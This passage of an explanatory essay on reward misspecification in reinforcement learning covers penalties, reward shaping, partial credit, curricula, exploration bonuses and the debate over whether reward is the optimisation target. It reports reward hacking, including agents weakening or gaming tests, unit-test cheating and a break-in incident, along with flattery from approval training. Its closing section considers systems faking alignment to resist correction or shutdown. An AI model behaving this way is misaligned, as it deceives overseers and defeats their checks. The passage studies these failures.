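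Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood sugar control, in a small grid world, and on a language model. In all of them, penalties on occupancy led to higher true reward than penalties on actions. Results with chi-squared divergence were less sensitive to the strength of the penalty than results with KL divergence. A separate neural network has to estimate the divergence because it can't be computed directly.

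The designer doesn't need the full goal, but choosing the penalty properly requires knowing r, which in turn requires some true rewards for the base policy's behaviour. The base policy matters too. In the traffic simulation, average speed correlates well with short commutes when cars drive as people normally do, but Pan and colleagues found a negative correlation between the two in the merging task, under policies they had already trained.

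### Discounting rewards that look unreliable

A developer can reduce the reward where there are signs that it may be wrong, instead of penalising all unfamiliar behaviour equally. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, a 2026 paper by Disha Singha, uses two such signs: disagreement among several networks that each estimate the future reward from an action, and disagreement among the people who score the action.

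A simple version subtracts the standard deviation of three people's scores from their average. Scores of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 become 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 have a higher average, but they become 1 − 1 = 0. A learner would then prefer the behaviour that everyone thinks is fairly good.

Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in small grid worlds than with existing methods. The other tests used two simulated walking and hopping robots, and the three "people" were also simulated. The result is promising on a small scale, but it is weak evidence about language models or real human judgements.

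The method doesn't need the true reward, but it assumes that large errors come with visible disagreement. If all three people give a worthless answer 2, their standard deviation is zero and the answer keeps its full score. The method can also lower the score of excellent behaviour just because it is unfamiliar or controversial.

### Short horizons with approval

Exploiting some faults raises the reward only several steps later. Suppose a coding agent first writes tests and then writes a program, and receives a reward of 1 if the program passes. The program passes 60% of the time with thorough tests and always passes with weak ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the later reward to the first step, so the agent learns to write weak tests.

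A myopic learner counts only the immediate reward for each step. Karwowski and colleagues found that performance on the goal fell slightly less when agents gave less weight to the future, but the correlation was only 0.07. Myopia on its own also leaves the learner no reason to take useful actions whose benefits come later.

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method from 2025, addresses this by adding an overseer who scores each step by how useful it seems for the long term. Training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier steps. If the overseer gives 0.9 to thorough tests and 0.2 to weak ones, the agent writes thorough tests. If the overseer can't tell them apart, the agent at least gains nothing by weakening the tests.

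The overseer needs to recognise a sensible step before seeing its results, which is easier than specifying the whole goal but still hard. An agent trained this way won't learn a good plan if its early steps look pointless to the overseer. It can still exploit a fault within a single step, for example by writing a program that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers.

### What a learner near its start can miss

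Containment assumes that moving far from the starting policy is dangerous. If the starting policy is poor and the slope misleads, staying close to that policy hinders improvement. The robot arm that flipped a Lego brick probably had a reward that favoured stacking. Holding it closer to a policy that flips bricks would make stacking even harder to learn. If the base policy never stacks, any policy that does has infinite KL and chi-squared divergence from it.

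A penalty can even give a sound reward a wrong maximum. In the theorem example, complete proofs start at one in 1,000 attempts and proofs with a gap at one in 10, with scores of 1 and 0.8. With a KL penalty, the ratio of complete proofs to proofs with a gap under the best policy is

0.01 × exp(0.2/β).

At a β of 0.1, 93% of the outputs are proofs with a gap and 7% are complete. If a gap makes a proof worthless, a perfect optimiser of the penalised reward would almost always produce worthless proofs, even though the grader's own maximum is right. Complete proofs outnumber those with a gap only when β is below about 0.043.

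Lowering β that far also removes the penalty's protection against the grader's other mistakes. Suppose the grader also gives a score of 2 to a worthless answer that the starting model produces once in 10,000 attempts. At a β of 0.043, the best policy gives that answer about a billion times as often as a complete proof. At higher values of β, proofs with a gap outnumber complete ones. No value of β makes complete proofs the most common output, so the developer would have to correct the grader's scores or start from a better policy.

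## Repairing a misleading slope

If the reward's maximum is right but the learner doesn't reach it, the developer has to make it easier to reach. They can add intermediate rewards, which is called reward shaping, or leave the reward alone and change where the learner starts or how it searches. Reward shaping is the most direct of these repairs, but also the most likely to create a wrong maximum.

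### Bonuses that made circling pay

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and ride to a goal. A bicycle that steers at random rarely reaches the goal, so they rewarded it for moving towards it. At first they did not penalize it for moving away, and the bicycle learned to ride in circles. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that approached the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

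In a simplified version, the bicycle starts at A, and the goal is three steps away, through B and C. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. Riding straight there has a return of 0.81, because the reward comes on the third step. Adding a bonus of 1 for each step towards the goal raises that return to 3.52, because the direct ride collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 in bonuses. A bicycle that shuttles between A and B forever collects a bonus on every other step, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26. The original reward had the right maximum, but the bonus has made it wrong, since shuttling now has a higher return than reaching the goal.

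OpenAI described a similar failure in 2016, in a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, yet the agent scored about 20% more on average than human players. Since circling earned more than finishing the race, this was a wrong maximum, and a better search wouldn't have helped. OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling.

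Penalties for wrong moves avoid the circling but can cause other problems. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* describes a grid world where the agent loses 1 for every move that isn't towards the goal. The return then counts wrong moves instead of time, and the designer has to know which moves are wrong. Suppose a wall blocks the direct route, and the way around it begins with two steps back. An agent that pushes against the wall forever scores 0, while one that takes the detour scores −2.

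### A bonus that cancels around a loop

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999 which bonuses are safe in every environment. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher for states that seem closer to success. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Their theorem says that adding this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved a converse. For any bonus that doesn't have this form, there are some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the bonus is optimal without it. A designer who knows the environment well may still get away with a different kind of bonus, but has no general guarantee.

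The proof that the bonus is safe takes only a few lines. Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its total discounted bonus over T steps is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})).

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The same happens to every other state between the first and the last, which leaves

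γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as the run continues. The bonus therefore lowers every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, Φ(s₀). A policy that was better than another by 0.3 is still better by 0.3, so the full ranking of policies stays the same.

Suppose A, B and C have potentials of 0, 1 and 2, and the bicycle rides from A to C and back.

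| Move | Bonus | Discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8 | 0.72 |
| C to B | 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1 | −0.891 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1 | −0.729 |
| Whole loop | | 0 |

The loop earns nothing, however often the bicycle repeats it. If the goal has a potential of zero, the last step of the direct ride has a bonus of −2. This cancels what the first two steps earned, so the direct ride keeps its return of 0.81.

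The factor γ in the formula is easy to forget. Without it, the step from A to B earns as much as the step back loses. The loss comes one step later, so discounting makes it smaller than the gain. With potentials of 0, 10 and 20, shuttling between A and B forever is worth (10 − 9)/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26, while riding to the goal is worth 3.61.

### Endings need care

If a run ends after T steps, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't shrink away. It can then differ between policies, and so change their ranking.

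Keep the potentials of 0, 10 and 20, and suppose that a ditch two steps from A also ends the run, with no reward. The ditch is right beside the goal, so a designer who sets potentials by straight-line distance might give the ditch 29 and the goal 30. Riding into the ditch then has a return of 0.81 × 29 = 23.49, which is higher than the return of 0.729 × 30 + 0.81 = 22.68 for riding to the goal. If both endings have a potential of zero, the returns go back to 0 for the ditch and 0.81 for the goal. A time limit can cause the same fault if a run that stops near the goal keeps its high potential.

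Knox points out that even adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best when runs have different lengths. Suppose the designer drops the potentials and adds 0.2 to the bicycle's reward at every step. The direct ride is then worth 0.81 + 0.2 × 2.71 = 1.35, but riding around forever is worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so it is better never to arrive.

### The same ranking, and sometimes the same slope

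The cancellation that protects the maximum also limits what potential-based shaping can repair. Shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so it doesn't change the gradient of the expected return. A policy gradient method with exact gradients would take the same steps with or without the bonus, so if it stalled at a proof with a gap before, it would stall there again.

When a language model writes a whole answer and then receives a grade, the bonus subtracts the same number from the score of every answer to a given prompt, so the same answers still score above average. To change which answers gain probability first, the developer has to change the scores of some answers relative to others, and then the theorem no longer applies.

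Potential-based shaping helps learners that don't work with complete returns. Q-learning, for example, updates its estimate for an action from the next reward and its current estimate of what follows. Without shaping, it sees no value in any action until the bicycle reaches the goal. With potentials of 0, 1 and 2, the first step from A to B earns 0.9 immediately, so the learner can begin to favor that step before it ever reaches the goal. Shaping can also reduce the noise in gradients estimated from samples.

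The potential can make this early guidance helpful or misleading, although it doesn't change the maximum. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps left, so A, B and C have potentials of −3, −2 and −1. Suppose also that the bicycle can end the run by falling over. Falling at A immediately earns a bonus of 0 − (−3) = 3, while riding on to B earns only 0.9 × (−2) − (−3) = 1.2. The complete ride is still better, at 3.81 compared with 3, but a learner whose estimates of future reward all start at zero will at first prefer to fall. Adding 3 to the potentials of A, B and C fixes this, because falling at A then earns 0 and riding on earns 0.9.

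Wiewiora's proof helps explain this. He showed that, for a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each state and action, potential-based shaping is equivalent to starting those estimates at the potentials. With negative potentials, the learner therefore starts with low estimates of the value of staying in the game.

The best potential of a state is the highest return available from it. For the bicycle this is 0.81 at A, 0.9 at B and 1 at C. Every step towards the goal then scores 0, including the last one, which earns the reward of 1. A step back from B to A scores 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.17, so a learner that looks only one step ahead would choose correctly. But a designer who knew these values would have little need for reinforcement learning. A rough guess at them can mislead the learner, as straight-line distance would in a maze with dead ends near the goal.

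Knox warns that designers often overlook the theorem's assumptions, including that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each state. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so the bonus can change what the network learns even though the ranking of policies stays the same.

Few designers seem to check. Of the eight closely studied self-driving papers that used shaping, only two acknowledged it, and none used a recognised safe method or kept the bonuses separate from the true reward. Knox recommends first writing a reward for the outcome, then adding any shaping as a separate function and tracking both returns during training. If the shaped return rises while the unshaped one falls, the agent is probably learning the wrong thing from the bonus.

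Another option is to shrink the bonus to zero during training. The final reward then has its original maximum, whatever form the bonus took. But the learner may settle on a bad policy while the bonus is large and have no slope to follow out of it once the bonus is gone.

Many designers adjust the reward until the agent does well. Knox reports a survey of 24 experienced practitioners in which 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. He also reports experiments in which the reward that worked best in one learning setup was not the best in another. One would expect this if the designers were repairing slopes, because a slope that suits one learner can mislead another.

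### Half marks for one constraint out of two

Partial credit gives a language model some reward for a half-right answer, so the reward rises in smaller steps instead of one sudden jump. It isn't potential-based, because it raises the reward for some answers relative to others.

Shang and colleagues tested partial credit by adding two constraints to each of 4,000 ordinary prompts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with GRPO, a policy gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. One reward gave an answer 0.5 for each constraint it satisfied. The other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. Both rewards have the right maximum, since only an answer that satisfies both constraints can earn 1.

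One pair of constraints required the answer to start with a verb and each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The first constraint is much easier than the second. When the model received partial credit for meeting one constraint, it learned only the easier one. It could learn both when it received credit only for meeting both.

To see why, suppose the model satisfies the easy constraint 30% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time, independently. For simplicity, treat all answers that satisfy the same constraints as a single output.

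| Answer satisfies | Probability | Rate of change of logit, partial credit | Rate of change of logit, full credit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.3% | 0.0025 | 0.0030 |
| Easy one only | 29.7% | 0.1025 | −0.0009 |

Half-right answers gain about 40 times as fast as fully correct ones when the reward gives partial credit, but they decline when it gives only full credit. Partial credit, which many designers would consider more helpful, therefore again draws training toward middling outputs.

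However, full credit was much less reliable than partial credit, which dependably achieved half the goal. In this setting, full credit taught the model both constraints in roughly half the runs and neither in the rest. Each training step used 16 prompts with 96 answers each, for a total of 1,536. If one answer in 10,000 were fully correct, only 14% of steps would include one. In all the other steps, every answer would earn zero, so the model would have nothing to learn from.

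The model may stay stuck because learning the easy constraint alone made it settle on answers that almost never satisfied both constraints. The small gap between scores of 0.5 and 1 is probably not the cause, since GRPO usually divides each group's rewards by their spread. Once every answer in a group satisfies the easy constraint, this division gives scores of 0.5 and 1 the same effect as scores of 0 and 1.

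Both rewards tended to work well when the model was about equally likely at the start to satisfy either constraint. One such pair required the answer to contain exactly 13 numbers and to put each word on a new line. Shang and colleagues found similar patterns with two other small models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct.

They also found exceptions. In one, the answer had to use every standard punctuation mark and mention at least seven names from a list. In another, it had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. At the start, the model was much more likely to satisfy one constraint in each pair than the other, but it still learned both quickly with partial credit. Full credit worked for one of these pairs and failed for the other. Full credit failed most often when the model almost never satisfied both constraints at the start. Initial probability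 is therefore a useful warning sign, but it doesn't reliably predict how easily a model will learn a constraint.

The experiments show that partial credit can do harm in ordinary training of a real language model, not only in equations. They don't establish how often it does, because the researchers tried several pairs for each model and reported ones whose results they considered representative.

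A developer can also use the two rewards in turn, starting with partial credit and then switching to full credit. Shang and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which this worked better than using full credit throughout, for models that almost never produced a fully correct answer at first. The timing of the switch presumably matters, because the model may already have settled on half-right answers if the switch comes too late, and may still never produce a fully correct one if it comes too early.

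### Demonstrations change the starting point

Demonstrations can bring the learner closer to the right behaviour without changing the reward. In the theorem example, the model initially writes a proof with a gap 10% of the time and a complete proof 0.1% of the time, and under policy gradient it gets stuck writing proofs with a gap for a very long time. Suppose the developer first trains the model to imitate some complete proofs, which raises their share to 10% as well and lowers failures to 80%. The reward still gives 0.8 to a proof with a gap, but complete proofs now reach 50% after about 10 units of training time.

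In the 1990s, Schaal, in *Learning From Demonstration*, used demonstrations to prime the estimates of a learning robot controller, noting that people rarely try to learn a task from scratch. Similarly, language model developers now often fine-tune a model on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning.

*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi et al., 2025) tested the effect of the starting policy on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy, while Llama-3.2-3B, a model of about the same size, reached only about 30%. Before training, Qwen already tended to check its work and go back after a mistake more than Llama did. When the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on examples of these habits, it caught up with Qwen after reinforcement learning.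 Examples with wrong answers worked about as well as those with right answers, so Llama seems to have learned a better way of searching, not just solutions to copy.

Demonstrations can't help with a task that nobody knows how to do. They can also pass on the demonstrator's limits if the model starts close to a mediocre solution and the reward gives that solution a fairly high score.

### Curricula begin with easier tasks

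A curriculum trains a learner first on tasks it can already do sometimes, then on harder tasks that build on what it learned. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so a group of 96 attempts has only a 9% chance of including a solution. But it solves two-step problems a quarter of the time. If practice on those raises its accuracy to 90% per step, and the skill carries over, it will solve the ten-step problem 35% of the time, with no change to the reward for that problem.

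Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, proposed changing the simulated world instead of the reward, much as a child might begin with training wheels. (A simulated bicycle trained with a curriculum has since learned to follow slaloms, lane changes and full circles, this time because its designers wanted circles.)

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this repair on a language model that had to find paths through a graph. At first, the model never solved the hard version, so a reward for correct answers taught it nothing. They tried methods that added denser rewards, encouraged more varied answers or assigned credit to individual steps more carefully, but none worked. When they mixed easier graphs into the training data, the model eventually learned to solve the hard ones. The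 result comes from one artificial task, but it suggests that changing how a model searches for solutions helps little when all of them are beyond its reach.

A curriculum helps only if the skills it teaches carry over to harder tasks. It can also teach a habit that works only on easy tasks, such as always taking the first path that looks promising, and the learner can then get stuck on a new mediocre solution.

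### Exploration bonuses change the search

An exploration bonus makes unfamiliar behaviour temporarily more attractive. A common version adds k/√n to the reward of a behaviour, where n is one more than the number of times the learner has tried it. The bonus fades with repetition, so in the long run the original reward determines which behaviour the learner prefers. Novelty search ignores the objective altogether.

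Reward B gives the five behaviours 3, 2, 1, 4 and 6. Suppose a learner started at the second, moved to the first and has now tried the first 99 times. If k is 10, the first behaviour scores 3 + 10/√100 = 4. The second, which it has tried once, scores 2 + 10/√2 = 9.1, so the learner moves back there. The untried third, fourth and fifth behaviours score 11, 14 and 16, so the learner continues on to the fifth. As the bonuses shrink, it settles there.

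If k is only 1, the first behaviour scores 3.1 and the second scores 2.7, so the learner never leaves the first. The bonus has to be large enough to offset the dip, so k is hard to choose without knowing how deep the dip is. Too large a bonus also keeps the learner exploring long after it has found the best behaviour.

A language model almost never writes exactly the same long answer twice, so counting answers is useless. In *CDE*, Dai and colleagues (2025) instead give a bonus for answers to which the model assigns low probability, and for cases where several estimates of future reward disagree. They report scores about three percentage points higher than with standard training on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The gain is modest, and low probability is an imperfect guide because nonsense can be improbable too.

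### Repairs that uncover a wrong maximum

An exploration bonus that helps a learner leave a bad behaviour can also lead it away from a good one. Under reward D, which gives the five behaviours 6, 1, 2, 3 and 4, a learner that starts at the third ends at the fifth, as the designer wants. With the same exploration bonus (k = 10), it works its way back along the row until it finds the first behaviour, the worst of the five. It stays there after the bonuses have faded, because the first behaviour's reward of 6 is the highest.

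The maximum was wrong from the start, but the search was too weak to reveal this before the exploration bonus. Krakovna and colleagues conclude that, in general, correct rewards matter more as algorithms improve.

Demonstrations are less likely to uncover such a fault if it lies far from the behaviour they teach. Under reward D, a learner that starts at the fifth behaviour stays there. But if the rewards are 3, 2, 1, 6 and 4, a demonstration of the fifth behaviour puts the learner next to the wrong maximum, the fourth, and it moves there. Without the demonstration, a learner that started at the second behaviour would have ended at the first, which is even worse. So the demonstration both improves the outcome and uncovers a fault.

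A curriculum can help or hurt. A model that has learned to write longer programs may produce the intended solution more often, but it may also become able to cheat the tests, which it couldn't do before. The reward for passing the tests was always the same for both.

With language models, the same wider search can find a rare good answer or a rare overrated one, and training can then reinforce either. A developer who widens the search should therefore grade the highest-scoring new answers against the goal before training on them.

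Potential-based shaping never moves the maximum, so it cannot correct one that was already wrong. In the boat race, a potential-based bonus for progress around the course would have left circling in the lagoon as the best policy, because the original points would still have favoured it. To make finishing the race the best policy, the designer would have had to change the original points.

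## Whether the global maximum matters to a learner that searches locally

A wrong maximum does no harm if the learner never reaches it, as happened under reward D when the learner started at the third behaviour. If most real training resembles that case, knowing a reward's maximum does little to help a designer predict what the learner will learn.

### What a reward reinforces

Turner (2022) defends a similar view in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. Contrary to what many people expect, he thinks very capable agents probably won't become reward optimisers, because a reward only strengthens whatever computations led the agent to it.

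Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press triggers a training update. The update strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern recognising and picking up rubbish. The robot may later learn that it could trigger an update by pressing the button itself. But training has never strengthened a tendency to seek button presses, so this knowledge alone gives the robot no reason to press it. A robot that plans for tidy rooms even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would strengthen button-pressing and the rooms would end up less tidy.

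Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as reaching the goal. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success but produced people who mostly pursue other things.

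Some algorithms are proven to find the maximum. Value iteration, for example, keeps an estimate for every state and repeatedly passes each estimate back to the states that lead there, so a huge reward in a distant state eventually changes what the agent does in its current one. Turner argues that such guarantees don't carry over to real agents, because a robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

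An agent that never happens to try tampering with its reward during training gets no direct reinforcement for doing so, which supports Turner's point. He concludes that designers should stop looking for objectives that are safe to maximise and ask what kind of thinking each reward produces. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay's claims to model-free policy gradient methods, which don't plan with a model of the world.

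### Whether training would find reward-seeking anyway

The most detailed reply in the comments accepts that gradient descent won't find the best policy but doubts that this changes much. A policy that picks whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore one that tries to do the task, because no grader is perfect and the action that earns the most reward is sometimes not the one that best does the task. The commenter also points out that gradient descent builds abilities the model didn't start with. For example, GPT-3, an early large language model, began training with no grasp of what words mean.

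The disagreement partly depends on starting probabilities. Suppose a coding model earns 1 for writing whatever passes the tests, but only 0.95 on average for doing each task properly, because a few tests are faulty. Treat these as two outputs with independent logits. If the model starts out aiming at the tests 1% of the time, the earlier formula for two outputs gives about 1,080 units of training until it does so half the time. If it starts at one in a million, the formula gives about ten million units. So the commenter is right that training pushes the model toward aiming at the tests, but Turner may still be right about where a run of ordinary length ends up.

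Turner answers in the thread that a capable agent can avoid the maximum. An agent might learn to collect raspberries, worth 1 each, and then face a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it predicts that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future, and so collect fewer raspberries, it may never enter the maze. Another commenter finds this bizarre, since an agent that can predict this change can also predict the reward of 100 and plan to get it. He bets that EfficientZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model, would take the blueberry, though he reports no test. A third commenter points out that such agents plan with learned estimates of value, which needn't match the reward.

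Broad training probably makes reward-seeking more likely. Turner himself allowed for this in 2022, because a habit that helps only with mazes is strengthened only by mazes, while working out what earns reward could help with both mazes and sonnets. *Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of this idea in which reward-seeking reasoning that starts out rarer can still dominate if training is diverse enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in its starting probability requires multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that thinking explicitly about reward might also help a model find better strategies through exploration, even if it is bad at this at first. All of this depends on how well lessons from one task carry over to others, which has to be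 assumed in a toy model.

### What language models have done since

*Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) matches kinds of bad behaviour to training signals. Training on human approval produces flattery, as with GPT-4o. Training against an automatic checker can produce a "literal genie" that does anything to satisfy the check. The post's example is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A model graded by another language model learns to exploit the grader's errors, mostly on hard tasks that the grader judges unreliably. The matches are broad and drawn from famous cases, but they suggest that training does find many of a grader's mistakes.

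It is less clear whether they count against Turner. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, he says that his essay was never about systems exploiting a faulty specification. A model may cheat on tests because training reinforced passing them, without valuing reward for its own sake. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay, considers reward-seeking behaviour very likely and gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on unit tests as a real example, but he agrees that nobody should treat this as true by definition.

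A commenter on Turner's later post suggests that some models want to "solve the task" in a sense closer to the reward than to what people intended, so that tampering with the test code counts as solving it. The commenter doubts that OpenAI's o3 would seize control of its own reward signal if it could, but expects this milder tendency to make reinforcement learning unsafe for similar reasons. The motive may not matter much to a designer whose reward function has a wrong maximum. In Pan and colleagues' simulation, for example, the car that waits forever on the slip road strands its passenger whether or not it values a high average speed.

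### Climbing compared with sampling

Gradient descent climbs a slope, though people often picture optimisation as drawing many samples and keeping one with a high score. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether a flawed proxy does more damage under one method than under the other.

Garrabrant's example is a program that designs rockets. In one procedure, the program optimises for written specifications, and a person looks through its designs until one seems acceptable. In the other, the program also optimises for that person's approval, as predicted by an accurate model. Garrabrant suspected that approval is a decent guide when someone samples designs but a poor one when a program optimises for it, because the program would find ways to win approval without making the rocket better. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, made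 him more worried.

He proposed a test that uses a true function and a proxy for it. The tester draws some points at random and moves others uphill on the proxy, then compares the true values of random points and points moved uphill that have nearly equal proxy scores.

Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and a colleague ran a version of this with small neural networks. The true function was a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons that took ten numbers between 0 and 1 and returned one number. They first trained it on 1,023 random data points, because untrained networks were so smooth and alike that a proxy could copy them too easily. The proxy had the same design but learned from only 50 values of the true function. They drew a million random points, moved each by 50 gradient steps on the proxy, and sorted both the original and the moved points into narrow bands of proxy score. They averaged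 the results over ten repetitions.

At the same proxy score, the points reached by climbing fairly consistently had lower true values than the random ones. Training the proxy to match the true function's slopes instead of its values reversed the result.

A one-dimensional example suggests why. Let the true value be x and the proxy be

x + 0.01 × sin(1000x).

The proxy is never wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −9 and 11 while the true slope is always 1. These swings create ripples that a proxy with accurate slopes would not have. Climbing takes almost every point to the top of a nearby ripple, where the proxy overstates the true value by about 0.01. Random points fall on peaks and dips alike, so their errors average out. At equal proxy scores, the true value of climbed points is therefore about 0.01 lower on average than that of random points.

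The experiment used tiny networks and random functions, which may be nothing like human approval. The researchers checked for bias from their sorting and found an error of at most about 0.01. They also confirmed that picking the best of 100 random points gave the same results as random points, as it should once the proxy scores are equal. But climbing usually reaches higher scores with the same number of points, and comparing points at equal scores leaves out this major difference between the methods. Another person tried something similar with random polynomials and couldn't draw any useful conclusion.

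Other answers to Garrabrant explain why neither local search nor random sampling is likely to be safer in general. Rain that falls at random on the United States is much more likely to reach the mouth of the Mississippi than Death Valley, although Death Valley is lower, because far more land drains into the Mississippi. Local search similarly favours maxima that many starting points lead to. Working rockets probably have many nearly working rockets around them, while a design that spells out a persuasive message to the examiner would stop persuading after a small change. If so, local search would be safer than random sampling. But if the proxy's errors are narrow peaks with broad bases, local search finds them and random sampling mostly misses them.

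### Misspecification or failed optimisation

Alignment researchers often sort failures into outer and inner misalignment. Roughly, a failure is outer if the reward doesn't capture what the designers want, and inner if the reward does capture it but the trained system pursues something else. A wrong maximum is an outer failure, but people disagree about how to classify a misleading slope.

*A misalignment taxonomy* classifies "gradient misalignment" as inner misalignment. A commenter replied that it is definitely outer, since the designers specified the gradient badly. The taxonomy's author agreed that the case wasn't obvious, but thought that by this reasoning any inner failure could count as a failure to specify the right training. The author prefers to ask whether the objective differs from what the designers intended or the AI differs from the objective. Reward B gives its highest score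 to the behaviour the designer wants, so by that test the failure is inner.

*Outer vs inner misalignment* (Ngo, 2022) gives several definitions of the two terms, which classify slope faults differently. The first definition applies to a policy that already earns high reward in training and is then observed in a new environment. Competent but undesirable behaviour there is an outer failure if it scores highly under the original reward and an inner failure if it doesn't. Incompetent behaviour is neither. A learner stuck at the first behaviour under reward B fails during training itself, so incompetence is the closest fit.

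Another of Ngo's definitions classifies a failure by its cause. The failure is outer if incorrect training rewards caused it, and inner if it came from the learner's tendency to pick up some patterns more readily than others. He suggests measuring this by how much the designers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the failure. Under reward B, one change is enough. If the third behaviour earns 3.5 instead of 1, a learner that starts at the second and takes the larger improvement goes right and continues to the fifth.

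| Failure | Does the objective differ from the intention? | Would changing one reward prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward A, learner settles at the 4th | Yes, so outer | Yes, so outer |
| Reward B, learner stuck at the 1st | No, so inner | Yes, so outer |
| Fair score of 0.8 for a proof with a gap | No, so inner | Mostly, but the new score would be unfair |

The last row is a problem for the causal definition, because no reward there is incorrect, yet lowering one would greatly shorten the delay. Starting the learner somewhere better would also fix the second and third cases without changing the reward. A misleading slope is a mismatch between a reward and a learner, so it seems wrong to fault only one of them. Which one is called faulty matters in practice mainly when a team can change only one of the two.

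### Whether slope faults fade as systems improve

If a misleading slope is a kind of incompetence, it might matter less than a wrong maximum. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) distinguishes systems that become confused in new situations from systems that stay competent but pursue the wrong objective. He considers the second kind more dangerous because a capable agent might, for example, resist being shut down. A commenter adds that capability failures will probably go away as systems grow, while alignment failures get worse.

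The evidence in the earlier sections gives this some support. Better exploration frees a learner from the first behaviour under reward B but leads it to the bad maximum of reward D, and Pan and colleagues' larger networks exploited faults that smaller ones missed. A stronger model is also more likely to write complete proofs from the start. When it begins by writing them 10% of the time instead of 0.1%, the long stall at proofs with a gap disappears.

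But developers give stronger models harder tasks. Even after the model in the curriculum example improves to 90% accuracy per step, it solves a 66-step problem only about once in 1,000 attempts. It can then stall at a mediocre answer to the new problem, and Shang and colleagues' theorem puts no upper limit on how long the stall can last. A slope fault can also be serious, as with reward B, which leads the learner to the worst of the five behaviours.

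Habits that a model forms early can also outlast the weakness that produced them. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" training, in which the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it happens to explore first. Policy gradient with independent logits behaves this way. Suppose a trick earns a reward of 1, a sound method earns 1.01, and everything else earns 0. The model starts by using the trick 2% of the time and the sound method 1% of the time, and the rest of its probability is spread over many rare failures.

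| Share of attempts that fail | Trick | Sound method |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2% | 1% |
| 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.2% |

The reward function has the right maximum, and the model looks far more capable at the end than at the start. But the trick, which was twice as common as the better method at first, is now more than 400 times as common, so very few samples show the better method. Later training could still correct this, especially if the developer notices the trick and penalises it.

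A sufficiently capable system might resist that correction. Ngo describes two ways that systems which keep learning after deployment might respond to new feedback. Their goals might change quickly, because such systems learn efficiently. Or a penalty might teach them only that people catch this kind of misbehaviour, and leave their goals unchanged. People also learn fast but keep some childhood drives despite years of discouragement. *A misalignment taxonomy* uses the term "precocious misalignment" for a system that develops a wrong goal partway through training, realises this, and acts to protect the goal from further training, for example by pretending to be aligned.

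In such cases, which remain mostly speculative, more capability makes an early mistake harder to undo. The claim that slope faults fade seems reasonable for a robot that learns to travel on its back, but it seems a poor guide for a system that understands its own training.

### Stopping the updates early

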